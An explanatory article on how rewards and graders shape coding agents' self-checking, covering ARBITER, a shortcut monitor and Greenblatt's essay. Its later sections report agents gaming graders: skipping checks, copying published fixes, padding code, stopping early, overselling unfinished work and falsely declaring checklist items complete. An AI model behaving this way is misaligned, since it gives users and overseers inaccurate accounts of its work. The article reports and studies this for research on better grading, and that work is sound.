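The turn-level reward improved test validity, which it measured, but led to few extra repairs. The share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90% during training, faster and more steadily than with the outcome reward alone. Yet the finished model corrected only 3.4% of the solutions it had first got wrong, compared with 3.2% for the model trained on outcomes. It may have failed to find the errors, or it may have found them and been unable to solve the problem.

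The same method helped more when applied to a stronger starting model, which had earlier training in mathematics. Given up to 19 turns, this model corrected 10.6% of its wrong solutions and spoiled only 0.2% of its correct ones. Its success rate rose from 36.9% after the first turn to 42.4%. The model had trained with at most three turns, so what it learned still helped when it had more.

As a side effect of the outcome reward, the model's first attempts became less accurate late in training, even though its final answers kept improving. Its responses also grew longer. Jin and colleagues suggest that a reward given at the end mostly improves the last steps. If so, training can produce an agent that depends on revision to fix a poor first attempt.

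### Rewarding the input that breaks the program

Training can also reward a model for finding the bug. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model called ARBITER to judge whether competition programs written by other models are correct. ARBITER reads the problem and the program, and can run any experiments before it answers. If it judges the program incorrect, it normally also has to supply an input on which the program fails. An automatic checker tests whether the problem allows that input, then compares the program's behaviour on it with a reference solution's.

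For a wrong program, the reward is the sum of these parts:

| What ARBITER achieves | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that the program is wrong | 0.05 |
| Supplies code that generates an input | 0.05 |
| The problem allows the input | 0.10 |
| The program fails on the input | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

For the buggy shipping rule, a check that uses an €80 order would score at most 0.20, because the program handles that order correctly. A check that uses a €50 order could score the full 1.00. This reward therefore gives little credit for valid but useless checks, which received full marks in the previous example.

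Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding only the verdict. In their training data, 85% of the programs were wrong, so the model could score well by rejecting nearly all of them without checking. The average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to below one. The training reward rose, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. This is direct evidence that a reward can teach a model to stop checking, because the model could run tests and did so at the start, but it could earn as much reward by guessing.

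Rewarding the model for working counterexamples gave much better results. ARBITER found an input that broke the program in 62.7% of cases, up from 40.6% for the same model with the same tools before training. On a benchmark of 900 programs, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. Two-thirds of those programs were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have scored about 67%. Before training, the model did only slightly better than that, even though its only task was to find errors.

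So training on this signal works for a separate verifier, but Deng and colleagues didn't train an agent to find errors in its own code, where it might repeat its misreading of the task. Competition problems also come with precise rules and reference solutions, which most software projects lack. ARBITER can still earn the full reward for accepting a correct program without testing it, because no single input can prove a program correct.

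In one version of a further experiment, ARBITER lost 0.5 points during training whenever it accepted a wrong program. On the harder part of the benchmark, which has 210 correct and 420 wrong programs, the reported rates imply that it then accepted 31 wrong programs instead of 46, but rejected 78 correct ones instead of 49. The penalty mostly made the model less likely to accept any program, without clearly making it better at telling correct programs from wrong ones.

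A verifier like this can still help a coding agent. When GPT-OSS-120B used ARBITER's feedback to revise its solutions to the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics problems, its expected score was 385, compared with 335 when it used the official judge's verdicts under the same submission limit. In other refinement tests, a written explanation of the bug usually helped more than the code that produced a failing input, which leaves the agent to work out why the input fails.

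### What happens when length costs points

Companies have good reasons to discourage long sessions, since users pay for them and wait for them. But checking makes a session longer, so a penalty on length can also penalize checking.

In *Beyond the Verdict*, some penalty for length was useful. Without one, ARBITER's median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens over 50 training steps. The share of attempts that the system cut off, nearly always for running out of time, rose from 14% to 27%. Deng and colleagues then subtracted 0.6 points from the reward for successful attempts that were unusually long for their group. They did not penalize failed attempts or successes on problems that the model rarely solved.

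One run applied this penalty at every step. ARBITER's rate of finding a breaking input peaked at 62.3%, when the median response had fallen to 17,200 tokens. As responses shrank further to 12,900 tokens, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7 and the rate of finding a breaking input fell to 59.1%. The final training therefore alternated between periods with and without the penalty.

This is only one training run, and the three-point loss is modest, but it suggests that a length penalty can first remove waste and then start to remove useful investigation. In Ding and colleagues' file-format task, a reward that penalized each test also led the model to run fewer tests, although that model had been testing too much.

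A hard token limit can have a similar effect. ARBITER got no points if it used up its token budget before giving an answer. Suppose the example agent trains under the same rule and is close to its limit. Testing would raise its pass rate from 70% to 79% if the agent finishes within the limit, so the test is worth running only if the risk of hitting the limit is below about 11%. An agent trained under tight limits could therefore learn to submit without testing, and might keep doing so when a user gives it a larger budget.

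None of the experiments covered here applied a length penalty to a coding agent and measured how it checked its own work. Shorter sessions could result from fewer checks, but also from less repeated reading or fewer failed edits.

### Why a grader that works now may fail later

All of these rewards depend on a grader that can recognise good work. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed grader can do this indefinitely, because a grader only approximates what the user wants. Early in training, the agent raises its score mostly by doing better work. As it improves, it becomes more likely to find places where the score differs from what the user wants, and training then reinforces behaviour that exploits those differences.

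The Qwen Team wants a grader to be cheap enough for training, true to the user's intent and hard to fool, but finds that the usual choices achieve only two of the three. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what users want. A language model that reads the work can assess much more of what users want at low cost, but a stronger agent can learn to fool it. Human experts are true to the user's intent and hard to fool, but having them grade every training attempt is too expensive.

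The team saw the problem with ordinary software fixes. Its agent passed 72.3% of the time when it found and used a published solution, compared with 60.0% overall. An outcome reward will tend to strengthen the habit of searching for published solutions. It gives the agent no reason to test its own repair, since copying an accepted fix already works.

The team then trained a model with a monitor that inspected each session and penalised shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

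| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor had the higher total, but it solved far fewer tasks by legitimate means, and its legitimate success rate fell sharply towards the end of training. The monitor can't detect shortcuts that nobody has described to it, so the team had an agent look for new ones throughout training and added them to the list. The "clean" figures may still include some undetected shortcuts.

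Graders that judge by appearance have a different weakness. When models scored web pages from screenshots and source code, the agents learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. With a grader that clicked through the page in a browser, code length stayed stable and the pages scored higher on held-back tasks.

Using an agent as the grader doesn't solve the problem either, because the grader may check as poorly as the agent it grades. When the Qwen Team had a model assess whole code repositories, it often read the code without running anything. When it did write tests, the tests were often too simple, or covered single functions without checking that the whole program worked. It also excused failing tests and sometimes repaired the code before grading it.

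Over four versions of the prompt, the grader's success at picking the best of up to four candidates rose from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a fifth version with still more rules lowered it to 59.6%. The grader was still somewhat useful for training. A model trained on work it had approved scored 23.5 on a repository-building benchmark, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same amount of randomly chosen work.

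### Does poor grading explain overselling?

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, applies this concern to everyday use. Greenblatt reports that agents often stop early on large tasks, say they have finished and play down what is missing. He argues that the main cause is how companies grade tasks that are hard to check.

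Greenblatt's observations come mostly from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets one part of a program continue while another part waits. The agent wrote new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. It did none of the testing its plan called for, and the existing tests passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had actually converted the program, it said it had not.

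He also found that the agents tended not to test a finished program from start to finish, even when he asked them to. They favored narrow unit tests that were likely to pass. He guesses that failing tests coincided with low rewards in training, so the models learned to avoid them while still appearing to test.

A grader could train an agent not to check its work. Suppose the grader reads only the agent's final report and gives 0.9 points to a confident report and 0.6 to one that admits a problem. An agent that doesn't test can write the confident report, but one that tests and finds a bug it can't fix must either admit the problem and lose 0.3 points or hide it. For an honest agent, checking can therefore lower its score but never raise it, however much checking would help the user.

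Greenblatt suggests that agents may stop early because training penalised length, or because they lost all reward when they ran out of context (the amount of text a model can handle at once). Opus 4.5 often finished just before its context was full, which fits the second explanation. Opus 4.6 has a context five times as large but tended to stop when it was only 50–70% full, so learning to avoid the limit can't fully explain early stopping unless the model learned this with a smaller limit.

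Instructions didn't easily overcome the habit. Greenblatt wrote a checklist and set up the scaffold so that the agent couldn't stop until it declared every item complete. The agent sometimes declared them all complete when some weren't. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made overall results worse because the agent spent too much time on it. Splitting the work into smaller tasks and having a fresh agent review each one helped more.

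Greenblatt acknowledges that the explanation is uncertain. He can't always tell whether an agent was avoiding a problem or didn't understand it, and he attributes some of the poor testing to bad engineering judgement. He uses agents on unusually hard tasks with little supervision, so his experience may not be typical. He notes that many people at AI companies think current models do try to do what users ask. He also doesn't know how much of the behaviour would remain if companies fixed their grading.

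The pattern he describes would also appear if the agents lacked skill. Tasks that are hard for a company to grade are often hard for the agent to check too. An agent that can't tell whether its work is right may stop too soon and sound too confident, whatever reward it was trained on. Lack of skill is a weaker explanation in some cases, where the agent admits that work is missing as soon as it is asked. It evidently could notice the gap, although being asked directly also shows it where to look.

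Greenblatt's observations are good evidence that the behaviour occurs, at least in his kind of work, but much weaker evidence about its cause. To test the cause, a company would have to train two copies of one model on the same hard-to-check tasks with different graders. One grader could read only the agent's report, while the other ran the finished work. If poor grading is the main cause, the copy graded only on its reports should stop earlier and oversell its work more, including on new tasks.

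The closest experiments support parts of the argument. ARBITER stopped using its tools when its reward depended only on its verdict, and the web-page agents wrote longer code when the grader judged by appearance. Both results show that training with a poor grader can lead to superficial work, but neither experiment measured false claims of completion.

*The Verification Horizon* comes nearer to measuring how agents report their work. The Qwen Team collected over 125,000 sessions between engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and used a language model to label each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. It trained one model to imitate the sessions and another to favour responses the engineers had approved and avoid those they had rejected. On tasks the models failed to solve, the second model scored 26.5% higher for communication, which included explaining problems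 more clearly to the user. A language model gave these scores, so the second model may partly have learned to sound clearer. The tasks were also ordinary bug fixes with hidden tests, while Greenblatt's claim is about work much harder to check.

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would be much less severe within a year on tasks like his, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as good work, because companies have no reliable way to grade such work in training.
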